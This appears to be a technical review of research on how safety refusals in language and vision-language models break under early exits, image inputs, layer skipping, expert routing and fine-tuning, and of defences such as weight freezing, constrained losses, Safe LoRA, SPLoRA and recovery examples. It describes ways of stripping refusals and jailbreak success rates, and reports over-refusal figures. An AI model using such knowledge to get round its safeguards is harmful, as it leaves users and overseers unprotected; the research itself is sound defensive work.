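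$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4 A_{\max}\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\rho^2.$$

Here $L$ is an estimate of the new model's reward based on the old model's responses, and $A_{\max}$ is the size of the largest advantage. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight, and $\rho$ is the largest difference between the two models' output probabilities in any situation. An update that raises the right-hand side above the old model's reward must improve the true reward. This holds whichever encoder layer supplies the vectors, as long as the layer stays the same.

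But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such an update, and it requires the old and new models to be extremely similar. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the estimated gain can be at most $200\rho A_{\max}$, while the penalty is about $39{,}600\rho^2 A_{\max}$. The gain can exceed the penalty only if $\rho$ is below about 0.005, but clipping at 20% allows much larger steps. The theorem also concerns the reward model's scores, which aren't the same as harm. This reward model gave a small positive score to a response that agreed to make a bomb but included no instructions.

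### How much harm remains

The table shows the ASR, measured with the safety classifier Llama Guard, before and after training for exits from different parts of LLaVA-1.5's encoder. The last column gives accuracy on VQA-v2, a set of ordinary questions about pictures.

| Encoder layer used | Custom requests | Red-team requests | AdvBench | Accuracy on pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–8 | 75.4% → 45.2% | 53.8% → 18.4% | 83.3% → 67.9% | 24.8% → 24.9% |
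| 9–16 | 70.0% → 47.5% | 49.3% → 9.6% | 53.5% → 37.8% | 47.3% → 46.5% |
| 17–24 | 48.5% → 21.3% | 48.6% → 3.5% | 51.2% → 21.6% | 74.1% → 73.3% |
| Average | 64.6% → 38.0% | 50.6% → 10.5% | 62.7% → 42.4% | 48.7% → 48.2% |

Training reduced harm in every case and hardly affected accuracy. Harm fell by far the most on the red-team requests, which come from the same collection as the training requests. The custom set combines only ten requests with ten pictures, so it is a narrow test.

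Press accounts overstated the result. Bernstein wrote that the retrained model "reliably refused" dangerous queries, and TechRadar's *Researchers find a way to address the problem of AI forgetting* said it "consistently refused" them. On two of the three sets, the model still gave harmful answers to about 40% of requests on average.

The average also gives a lot of weight to exits that are too inaccurate to be useful. When the encoder stopped in its first eight layers, the model answered only about a quarter of ordinary picture questions correctly. Exits in the last eight layers matter more in practice because accuracy there was 74%. After training, the ASR for those exits was still about 21% on two of the sets.

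Three volunteers, who didn't know which model had written what, each labelled 200 responses, and their judgements differed from Llama Guard's. On the custom requests, they found harm in 29.5% of the untrained model's responses for the first eight layers, compared with Llama Guard's 75.4%. Early exits sometimes produce incoherent text, and Llama Guard once flagged a single Cyrillic letter as unsafe. For the last eight layers, the volunteers found harm in 66.0% of responses and Llama Guard in 48.5%, so the danger seems greatest at the exits where the model still works well. The volunteers also found a larger benefit from training, which reduced the average on the custom requests from 50.2% to 16.7%.

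Supervised fine-tuning on the same data helped much less, reducing Llama Guard's average on the custom requests only to 55.1%. After reinforcement learning, the model refused 4.0% of 150 harmless but alarming-sounding questions, compared with 4.7% before, so the training didn't make it refuse everything. Some of its safe responses were not really refusals, though. At one exit, it replied to a request for bomb instructions by saying that it wasn't sure what the user was asking.

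Each round of training also targets a single exit layer, so a developer who moves the exit would have to train and test the model again. Bachu and colleagues leave it to later work to train for all layers at once, because they think this might weaken the protection at each layer and reduce utility.

### Adding an image encoder to an aligned model

Vision-language models can refuse less than the language models they come from, even when every layer runs as intended. There is evidence for two explanations. The training that joins the image encoder to the language model may change the language model's weights, or the image may disturb its activations.

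Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, joined an image encoder to Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained the combination on common picture-and-text datasets, after removing anything that a text classifier or an image filter flagged as unsafe. The model became much less safe on text-only requests. On SORRY-Bench the ASR rose from 6.5% to 26.2%, and on WildJailbreak, a set that includes jailbreak prompts, from 10.9% to 58.1%. Its general abilities with text stayed about the same. Filtering the data didn't prevent the loss of safety, which is much like the effect of benign fine-tuning on text.

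They also tried adding safety training, either mixed in with the picture training or as a separate stage afterwards.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR, text only | ASR, with pictures | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy on pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10.4% | – | 68.0% | – |
| With image encoder | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
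| Safety training afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |

The original model refused 68% of harmless requests, so part of what it lost was over-refusal. Mixing in safety examples from a dataset about pictures restored refusals for pictures but did little for text. Safety training afterwards restored refusals for both but brought back the over-refusal. The large drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from one of three benchmarks, where the score fell from 61.2 to 2.0. The other two scores fell by 3 to 5 points, so the model may have stopped answering in the required form rather than lost its ability to interpret pictures.

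Lee and colleagues then compared the adapted model with the original layer by layer. They found substantial changes in layers 6 to 14, which earlier work had identified as important for safety. This doesn't prove that those changes caused the loss of safety. They recommend merging a model trained for safety with one trained for pictures, and report that this gives a better compromise than further training.

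Including a picture with a request can also make a model less safe. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, kept LLaVA-1.5-7B's weights fixed and changed its input. They used 1,110 harmful requests that the model could answer without looking at the picture. It gave unsafe responses to 61.5% of them with the original harmless picture, 56.9% with a blank image, 5.5% with a written caption in place of the picture, and 1.9% with no image. The content of the picture therefore can't explain most of the loss of safety.

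Liu and colleagues also looked at the activations for the last input token. Requests with an image, even a blank one, formed a separate cluster from requests without one. This supports the explanation that Bachu and colleagues gave for early exits, since here too unfamiliar vectors moved the language model away from the activations it had during safety tuning. The correction Liu and colleagues propose reverses the shift while the model is running:

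$$h^* = h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}}).$$

The activation for the actual input is $h$. The other two are activations for the same request, one without an image and one with a blank image. Their difference estimates the effect of having any image present, regardless of its content, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that effect to remove. The correction reduced unsafe responses from 61.5% to 3.2% and lowered scores by about two points on each of two utility benchmarks.

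The correction would probably produce refusals even if the shift had another cause, because it moves the model towards its activations for the same harmful request in plain text, which it nearly always refuses. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model's ability to refuse was intact. Using one average direction for the whole dataset avoids some of this problem, and it still reduced unsafe responses to 5.4%. Neither utility benchmark tests whether the corrected model refuses harmless requests.

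Newer models vary more. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) describes tests on four models that companies host and seven with public weights. Attaching an image changed how readily some of them refused, but none of the factors the researchers tried, such as whether a model was hosted or open, predicted which ones. Corrections like the one above may also not suit every model. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) reports that activations for refusals were clearly separate from others in Qwen3-VL, less so in LLaVA-1.6, and heavily mixed with them in Phi-3-Vision.

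Refusal rates also depend on the form of the answer. Some vision-language models can respond by marking a point or drawing a box on the picture, which a robot or another program can then act on. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, wrote 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether they asked for text or for a mark. Averaged across five models, refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower for marks than for text, depending on the type of harm. System prompts about safety didn't close the gap. Fine-tuning on refusals of such requests moved the models' activations towards the refusal direction, which suggests that the earlier safety tuning had not covered this kind of output.

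### Skipping layers in text-only models

Text-only language models can skip layers too. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) compared four ways of doing this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 32 layers. FlexiDepth uses a small router to decide, for each token, which of the last 16 layers to run. DiffSkip makes similar decisions but skips only the MLP blocks. LaCo and ShortGPT permanently reduce the model to 24 layers, LaCo by merging layers and ShortGPT by deleting them.

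| | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, HarmBench | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Responses stuck in a loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All layers | 8.3% | 3.8% | 67.0% | 70.4% | 0% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.7% | 12.0% | 65.5% | 65.7% | 4.2% |
| DiffSkip | 31.3% | 12.0% | 63.4% | 63.3% | 91.7% |
| LaCo | 41.7% | 20.8% | 33.9% | 2.6% | 88.5% |
| ShortGPT | 60.4% | 70.4% | 30.3% | 2.1% | 97.9% |

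FlexiDepth is the clearest case of a model losing refusals while keeping its other abilities. Its accuracy fell by less than five points on both tests, but it gave harmful answers to five times as many WildJailbreak requests (the percentages match 8 and 40 responses out of 96). The models with 24 layers lost nearly all their mathematical ability and mostly repeated themselves, so it is unclear how much usable harmful content their responses contained.

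Li and Harris tested when the skipped layers mattered by restoring them in FlexiDepth at different stages. Running every layer only while the model read the prompt reduced the ASR on WildJailbreak from 41.7% to 9.6%, while doing so only during the response reduced it to 36.4%. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding about the template tokens, since those come at the end of the prompt. But restoring the layers only for the prompt also increased refusals of harmless questions from 12.0% to 27.6%. Restoring them throughout lowered refusals to 7.2%, so the two stages seem to need the same treatment.

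Some layers mattered much more than others. On a set of WildJailbreak prompts, FlexiDepth had an attack success rate of 50.0%. Restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 while the model processed the prompt reduced the rate to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 had no effect. All these rates could come from a sample as small as 32 prompts, so the ranking of individual layers is uncertain.

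The model often still detected that a prompt was harmful. By layer 16, a probe could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts well. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 classified the prompt as harmful. Skipping one later layer rarely turned a refusal into compliance. It did so in six combinations of prompt and layer, while 170 other refusals didn't change.

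Li and Harris therefore trained a router to take safety into account. They first trained it to skip layers without degrading ordinary responses. They then changed its decisions for prompts that had led to harmful answers, regenerated the responses and trained the router to prefer the changes that made them safe. On WildJailbreak, this safety stage reduced the ASR from 46.8% to 30.2%. That is still more than three times the full model's rate, and only one fewer harmful response than DiffSkip if there were 96 prompts. The new router did better on other sets, such as human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench, where its ASR was 25.3%, compared with 55.4% for FlexiDepth and 9.0% for the full model. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU to 58.8%, more than eight points below the full model.

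Skipping layers saved about 30% of the computation on mathematics problems. On WildJailbreak, however, FlexiDepth used 78% more computation than the full model and the safer router used 35% more, because both gave more harmful answers, which are longer than refusals.

### Do refusals depend on a few experts?

Mixture-of-experts models leave out parts of the network by design. Many of their layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, while Mixtral has 8 and uses 2. If only a few experts handled refusals, a change in routing could remove them without affecting most other abilities.

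One way to look for such experts is to compare how often the router chooses each one on harmful and harmless prompts. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) uses entropy to measure how widely the differences are spread across experts. Entropy is low if the differences are concentrated in a few experts. It was 1.66 for OLMoE but 3.17 for Mixtral, which showed few apparent safety experts. The paper suggests that Mixtral's fewer, larger experts each have to do more kinds of work.

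However, these differences may have little to do with refusing. Harmful and harmless prompts are usually about different subjects, and an expert could be used more for harmful prompts because it handles, say, chemistry. *RARE* (2026) separates subject from behaviour by feeding a model the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer. Routing changed much less between the two responses than between requests on different subjects. Translation and coding requests modified to induce refusals also kept nearly the same routing. Routing therefore seems to depend mainly on the subject, and the decision to refuse may happen largely inside the experts or in the shared attention blocks.

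Refusals can still depend on routing. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which changing a few routers turned refusals into harmful answers. Liang and colleagues ran their own test on OLMoE. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights raised the share of harmless responses to one type of jailbreak from 10% to 100%. The share fell to 54% when they forced the tokens back to their original experts while the model read the prompt, so about half of the improvement depended on new routes.

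Their own method tries to put refusals into the experts. It takes pairs of prompts, a harmful request that the model refuses and a disguised version that it answers, and scores each expert by

$$\Delta = P(\text{active} \mid \text{disguised}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{refused}).$$

The method first freezes the router and trains only the experts with the highest scores to refuse. It then trains the router to send disguised requests along the same routes as plain ones. The model still gave harmless responses 96% of the time when the original routes were restored. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning favours this method, though, because its experts were trained to refuse on fixed routes, while ordinary fine-tuning changed experts and routes together, making them dependent on each other.

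Liang and colleagues argue that the selected experts, 10–15% of those in each layer, are responsible for the safety gain. Restoring their original weights reduced harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of random experts reduced them only to 92%. But the method had trained only selected experts, so restoring the random ones could do little because most had hardly changed. Copying just the trained experts into the original model is a more informative test, and it raised harmless responses from 10% to 74%. Training can therefore store much of a model's resistance to jailbreaks in a minority of experts, but this doesn't show that the original model's refusals were stored there.

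It is also unclear whether safety is concentrated in particular layers. In OLMoE, between 86% and 96% of the selected experts were in the first four of 16 layers, but the scores averaged over training were about as large in later layers. The method picks the experts with the highest scores in each small batch of prompts, and it mostly picked from the early layers because their scores varied most from batch to batch. The training also increased over-refusal. With several types of jailbreak in the training data, the share of harmless requests refused rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Fine-tuning all the weights led to far more over-refusal, between 50% and 97%.

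## Protecting refusals during later fine-tuning

Developers who want to fine-tune a model without losing its refusals can restrict which weights change, alter the training loss, add safety examples to the data, or repair the model afterwards. Researchers have tested most of these methods on chat models from 2023 and 2024. Several work well when the new data is harmless, but fewer do when it is harmful.

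### Freezing the weights behind refusals

If refusals depend heavily on a small part of the network, freezing that part during fine-tuning might preserve them. The results of two studies of this idea seem to conflict.

Wei and colleagues froze the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat that they scored as most important for refusals, then trained the rest on up to 100 examples from Alpaca. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful requests, measured by checking the responses against a list of refusal phrases.

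| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two thirds of the weights prevented more than half of the damage from fine-tuning on 10 examples, but almost none of the damage from fine-tuning on 100. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the frozen weights.

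Li and Kim froze whole units and trained on all of Alpaca or Dolly. Their lighter setting froze the safety units and the highest-ranked complex units, about 7.5% of the units in Llama-2. The stronger setting froze the safety units and all the complex units, about 72%. These are the ASRs on HEx-PHI according to the classifier Llama Guard:

| Model and data | Before | Nothing frozen | Lighter freezing | Stronger freezing |
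| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 2.4% | 18.4% | 12.1% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 2.4% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 5.8% | 33.9% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 5.8% | 60.0% | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 45.5% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 67.8% |

The rates are lower when GPT-4 is the judge and only responses with the worst score are counted. Freezing reduced the damage in every case but did not eliminate it. For Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, the rate fell from 16.1% with nothing frozen to 7.2% and 4.5% with the two freezing settings. For Llama-3 fine-tuned on Dolly, it fell from 37.2% to 28.2% and 23.6%.

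Li and Kim's method still helps after training on the whole of Alpaca, whereas the earlier one failed after 50 examples. They argue that this makes their method far more robust, but the number of examples is a poor guide to how much damage the training does. Both studies tested Llama-2 on AdvBench with no parameters frozen, using a list of refusal phrases to detect refusals. The attack success rate was 94% after Wei and colleagues' 100 examples and only 5.3% after Li and Kim's full dataset. The learning rate, batch size or number of passes through the data could explain the gap. Whatever the cause, Li and Kim were protecting the model from much milder damage.

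The results look more alike if we compare the share of the damage that freezing prevented. On the same test, Li and Kim's stronger setting prevented 63% of the increase in Llama-2's ASR. Wei and colleagues froze a similar share of the network and prevented 57% of the increase after fine-tuning on 10 examples. When fine-tuning on Dolly severely damaged Llama-3, the stronger setting prevented only about a third of the increase on AdvBench.

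Results still conflict on whether freezing a small part of the network protects refusals. Wei and colleagues found that freezing 10% of the weights did not help, while Li and Kim prevented nearly half of the damage by freezing 7.5% of the units. Freezing whole units may work better because fine-tuning can still change a unit if some of its weights remain free. Li and Kim also chose units that mattered more for safety than for utility, whereas Wei and colleagues ranked weights only by their importance for refusals. However, Li and Kim's lighter setting also benefited from an initial epoch (a full pass through the data) of training with the stronger setting. Running both methods with the same data and training settings would show how much the choice of units matters.

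Freezing weights does not guarantee that refusals will survive fine-tuning. Even LoRA, which freezes all the original weights, can weaken them. A frozen weight multiplies its input, so changes in earlier layers can alter its effect, and changes in later layers can cancel it. Li and Kim take the damage from LoRA as evidence that their method works because it freezes the right units. But they did not compare their method with freezing the same number of random units, which would be a better test.

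Freezing had little effect on utility in their tests. None of ten general benchmarks fell by more than about 1.1 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and the final training loss was no higher. To achieve this they trained for twice as many epochs, which could nearly double the computing cost. They also had to score all the units beforehand. (For Llama-3 they froze the first 12 transformer blocks because of limited computing power, so its results are harder to compare with the others.)

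### Constraining the first few tokens

Refusals in these chat models depend heavily on the opening words, so another option is to limit how much fine-tuning changes the model's predictions there. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual fine-tuning loss with

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right).$$

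Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the training response, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original model. The constant $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the loss limits change at that position.

The gradient shows how this works. Let $r$ be the probability that the new model gives the token divided by the probability that the original gave it. The gradient for that token is the ordinary one multiplied by

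$$w = \frac{2}{1 + r^{\beta_t}}.$$

At the start of training $r$ is 1, so $w$ is 1 and the model learns normally. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token of a response, 2 for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.1 from the sixth token on. If training has made the second token ten times as likely as it was, $w$ is about 0.02 and learning at that position has nearly stopped. The same increase from the sixth token on gives a $w$ of 0.89.

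The constraint mostly affects openings to which the original model gave a low probability. If the original gave a token a probability of 60%, $r$ can never exceed 1.67, and training can continue. If it gave the token 0.1%, the loss strongly limits how common training can make it. Harmful training data often requires such unlikely openings, because the aligned model would have refused.

The loss alone wasn't enough. At the start it behaves like the ordinary loss, and a few large steps can damage refusals before the constraint takes effect. Qi and colleagues therefore added a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. They also tested the warm-up and the constraint separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had an ASR of 1.5% before training:

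| ASR after training on | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Constrained loss | Constrained loss, warm-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

The constraint is valuable against harmful data. On harmless data, it added little to the warm-up, lowering the ASR by less than one percentage point on each of the three tasks, or at most about three responses out of 330. Without the warm-up, it prevented nearly all the damage from the database queries but almost none from the dialogue summaries.

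The warm-up probably helps because most of the damage happens early. Without it, training on the summaries raised the ASR to 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% after more than 600. Aligned models assign very high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the summaries begin without one. The first few updates are therefore large, and Qi and colleagues suspect that they also disturb the openings of refusals.

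The constraint lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%, but scores on the other two tasks fell by less than two points. The warm-up alone barely reduced performance, with 41.6% on mathematics. A developer who trusts the data should probably start with the warm-up alone. Fine-tuning on the harmless tasks made Gemma-7B only slightly less safe even without the constraint, and the constraint did not reduce its mathematics score.

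Applying the constraint only to the opening of each response was important. With $\beta_t$ at 2 for every token, the attack success rate after harmful training was just 0.5%, but accuracy on mathematics fell to 2.1%. With $\beta_t$ at 0.1 for every token, the attack success rate was 86.2%. The constraint should add little computation, because the loss uses the original model's probability for each token in the training data, which a developer can calculate once and store.

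### Keeping LoRA updates near the safety tuning

Several methods restrict the direction of a LoRA update instead of its effect on particular tokens. They compare it with the change that turned the base model into the aligned one. For one layer, let

$$M = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}, \qquad P = M(M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top.$$

Multiplying a LoRA update $\Delta = BA$ by $P$ keeps the part in the directions in which alignment changed the layer's output and removes the rest. Suppose alignment changed the output only horizontally. If an update moves the output 3 units horizontally and 1 vertically, its projection keeps only the horizontal move, so the distance between the update and its projection is 1. For an update that moves the output 1 unit horizontally and 3 vertically, the distance is 3, so these methods treat it as more dangerous.

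Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains normally and then replaces the updates that differ most in direction from their projections. Ao, Dong and colleagues, in *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025), proposed deleting suspicious updates altogether. Their method, SPLoRA, computes

$$d_i = \lVert \Delta_i - P_i\Delta_i \rVert_F$$

for each layer $i$, rescales the distances and removes the ten updates with the highest scores. The rescaling subtracts the average distance and multiplies by a factor that all the layers share, so it doesn't affect which ten have the highest scores.

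SaLoRA, from 2025, also restricts LoRA updates to preserve safety. Patel and colleagues group it with Safe LoRA as a method that keeps updates within safety-aligned subspaces. Restricting updates during training may have an advantage over projecting them afterwards, which can remove something the task needed. If a layer computes with $W + PBA$ from the start, training can adjust $B$ and $A$ to learn the task within the allowed directions.

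Ao and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. They judged whether attacks succeeded by checking responses against a list of refusal phrases. Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR) followed by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| ASR / summary score | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
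| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 5.2% / 21.9 | 6.6% / 26.4 | 9.3% / 23.6 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 25.3% / 31.0 | 23.5% / 35.4 | 70.5% / 32.6 |
| Safety-data method | 14.3% / 27.4 | 9.0% / 35.2 | 76.6% / 33.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 8.6% / 29.2 | 9.4% / 36.0 | 33.6% / 33.7 |
| SPLoRA | 6.9% / 30.9 | 8.9% / 37.8 | 25.6% / 34.3 |

SPLoRA brought both Llama models close to their original safety and preserved nearly all of the summarization skill they had learned, but Gemma still complied with about a quarter of the harmful requests. After fine-tuning on Alpaca without harmful examples, Llama-2's attack success rate was 25.2% with ordinary LoRA, 7.4% with Safe LoRA and 4.6% with SPLoRA.

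There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. When the Alpaca data did contain harmful examples, SPLoRA's ASR was 7.2%, less than half the original model's 15.5%. The repaired model may have refused too much, or its answers may have contained more of the listed phrases. Ao and colleagues did not test it on harmless requests that look dangerous. One of their average harmfulness scores is 0.79 on a scale that starts at 1, so at least that score must be wrong.

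The theory behind the projection is also weaker than the results. The method limits which directions an update uses, but not whether it moves forwards or backwards along them. An update equal to $-M$ would turn the aligned layer back into the base layer, but it lies entirely within the allowed directions, so projection leaves it unchanged and its distance is zero. $M$ also contains everything that changed during alignment, including the ability to follow instructions, so its directions aren't specific to safety.

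The formula for $P$ also has a problem when $M$ is a square matrix of full rank, because $P$ is then exactly the identity matrix and leaves every update unchanged. Llama-2's attention matrices are square, and ordinary training should change them in all 4,096 independent directions, so all the distances should be zero apart from rounding errors. The actual calculation may use an approximation that the printed formula omits, or SPLoRA may mostly remove the largest updates, because larger updates tend to have larger rounding errors. Comparing SPLoRA with removing the ten largest updates regardless of direction would help test the second explanation.

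Safe LoRA and SPLoRA need no safety data or further training, but they do need the base model's weights, which some developers don't publish. Ao and colleagues report that SPLoRA also made the model about 12% faster, but they compared it with the original model, which has no LoRA additions to remove. If developers add a LoRA update directly into the original weights, deleting it afterward saves no time.

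### Mixing in safety examples

Fine-tuning can damage refusals partly because the new data never calls for one. Adding requests paired with refusals changes the objective to

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{refusal}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the safety examples. An update that makes the refusals less likely now raises the second term, so training pushes back.

The safety-data method in the table above comes from Bianchi and colleagues, and its results varied widely. It reduced Llama-3's ASR from 23.5% to 9.0%, about as well as SPLoRA did, but it left Gemma slightly worse than ordinary LoRA did. On Alpaca mixed with harmful examples, it lowered Llama-2's ASR only from 80.8% to 78.6%, probably because the harmful examples teach the model to answer the same kinds of request that the safety examples teach it to refuse. The comparison may not be a fair test of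 simple mixing, because Ao and colleagues describe the method as adversarial training, whereas Bianchi and colleagues just added safety examples to the instructions.

Ao and colleagues also tested a variation by Wang and colleagues (2024) that pairs the safety examples with a secret prompt. This is meant to teach the model to associate the prompt with refusing, so that a fine-tuning service can later place it before each user's request. There was only one safety example for every ten harmful ones. After training on the summaries, the ASR was 15.1% for Llama-2 but 69.6% for Gemma, almost the same as without protection.

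When the fine-tuning data is harmless, very few safety examples may be enough, since Guo and colleagues needed only ten to repair the damage afterwards. The examples need to resemble the requests the model will receive. Lee and colleagues' safety examples about pictures did little for text-only requests.

The extra computation is roughly proportional to the amount of added data. Adding 100 safety examples to 1,000 others of similar length makes each pass through the data about 10% longer. The loss of utility varied. In the summary test, the method lowered Llama-2's score by 3.7 points compared with ordinary LoRA but hardly changed Llama-3's. Bianchi and colleagues found that adding too many safety examples can also cause over-refusal.

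### Repairing a model by merging or transplanting

A developer can also fine-tune without any protection and then restore part of the original model. The simplest way is to merge the two models, giving the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ a share $\alpha$ and the original weights $\theta_{\text{aligned}}$ a share $1-\alpha$. For a LoRA model, this multiplies every update by $\alpha$. SPLoRA instead sets $\alpha$ separately for each update, using zero for ten updates and one for the rest.

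Whether merging can keep both the refusals and the new skill depends on their margins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning changes the margin for refusing a harmful request from 2 to −1, and the margin for the right answer in the new task from −2 to 4. Let $\alpha$ be the fine-tuned model's share of the merge. If margins average as the weights do, the merged model refuses when $\alpha$ is below 2/3 and gets the task right when it is above 1/3, so an equal merge does both. But if harmful data had pushed the refusal margin to −5, $\alpha$ would have to be below 2/7 to restore the refusal, which is too low for the task. Merging is therefore more promising when the damage is mild. The best evidence so far is Lee and colleagues' success with merging vision-language models.

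Transplanting restores only the parts that matter most for refusals. Patel and colleagues describe a 2025 method, NLSR, that copies safety-critical neurons from an aligned reference model into the damaged one. In general, if $m$ is 1 for each weight to restore and 0 for the others,

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = m \odot \theta_{\text{aligned}} + (1-m) \odot \theta_{\text{tuned}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one.

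Transplanting the original weights back after fine-tuning differs from freezing them beforehand, even though the chosen weights end up with the same values. If a developer freezes them first, the rest of the network learns the new task with those values in place, whereas a transplant replaces values that the rest of the network has adapted to. The transplant could therefore disrupt the new skill, and the restored weights might not produce refusals if their inputs have changed. Transplants can still partly work, as Liang and colleagues found when they copied only their safety-trained experts into the original OLMoE.

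Merging and transplanting require little computing beyond copying or averaging weights. Choosing $\alpha$ or which weights to restore requires more, because the developer has to test several candidates on both refusals and the new task. A merge that restores the refusals may also remove some of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

### Who controls the training

All these methods depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the fine-tuning. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can unfreeze the weights, use the ordinary loss, leave out the safety examples or skip the repair, and none of these methods changes the model in a way that would prevent this.

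A company that runs a fine-tuning service can protect a model without the customer's cooperation, because the company controls the weights and the training code, and the customer supplies only the data. Qi and colleagues designed their loss with this situation in mind. In their most relevant test, fine-tuning on harmful examples, the ASR was 4.6% with the loss instead of 88.9% without it. The loss also reduced the ASR to about 8% and 11% in two other tests with data meant to weaken safety. But all three datasets came from earlier work, so these results don't show how well the loss would resist data designed to get around it.

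A service can also combine methods and test the finished model before the customer uses it. The tests need to cover both harmful requests and the customer's own task, because a service that protects refusals by undoing the fine-tuning hasn't provided what the customer asked for. Customers who can get an open-weight model may then fine-tune it themselves.

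## Training refusals that are harder to lose

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can retrain, compress or merge them, so any protection for the refusals must already be in the weights. A developer can train for one expected change, as Bachu and colleagues did for early exits from an image encoder, but nobody can anticipate every change. Researchers have therefore looked for training that makes refusals more robust in general.

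### Refusals that can start late

The safety of chat models from 2023 and 2024 depended heavily on the first few words of a refusal. Qi and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence with safety recovery examples, in which the model sees a harmful request and the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and learns to continue with a refusal. For example, a training response to a request for a housebreaking guide might begin "Step 1: Find out when" and continue with "I cannot fulfill your request."

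They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimize

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The harmful opening appears only as context, so the model isn't trained to write it. The second term uses ordinary instructions $x'$ with responses $y'$ that the original model wrote, which discourages changes to its normal behaviour. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used only 256 safety examples.

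The table shows how often the model gave a harmful response when its answer already began with part of a harmful one.

| Harmful tokens already written | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| With recovery examples | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

These tests go up to only 40 tokens, well within the range covered in training, so they don't show whether the model would also stop after several paragraphs. The training helped less against jailbreak prompts produced by automatic search, which still succeeded on 18.4% of HEx-PHI requests, compared with 36.5% before. Ordinary responses got slightly worse, with their win rate against those of an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

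Recovery examples also reduce the damage from benign fine-tuning, though harmful fine-tuning still breaks the refusals. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and tested it on AdvBench. After fine-tuning, the original model scored 21.4 and one trained with recovery examples scored 4.4. They call this score a "Harmfulness Rejection Rate" but treat lower values as better, so it is presumably the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered.

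Their own method looks for tokens that the base model still favours more than the aligned model does, and trains the aligned model away from them. Part of the training copies an exaggerated version of the aligned model, with token scores

$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,z_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\,z_{\text{base}}.$$

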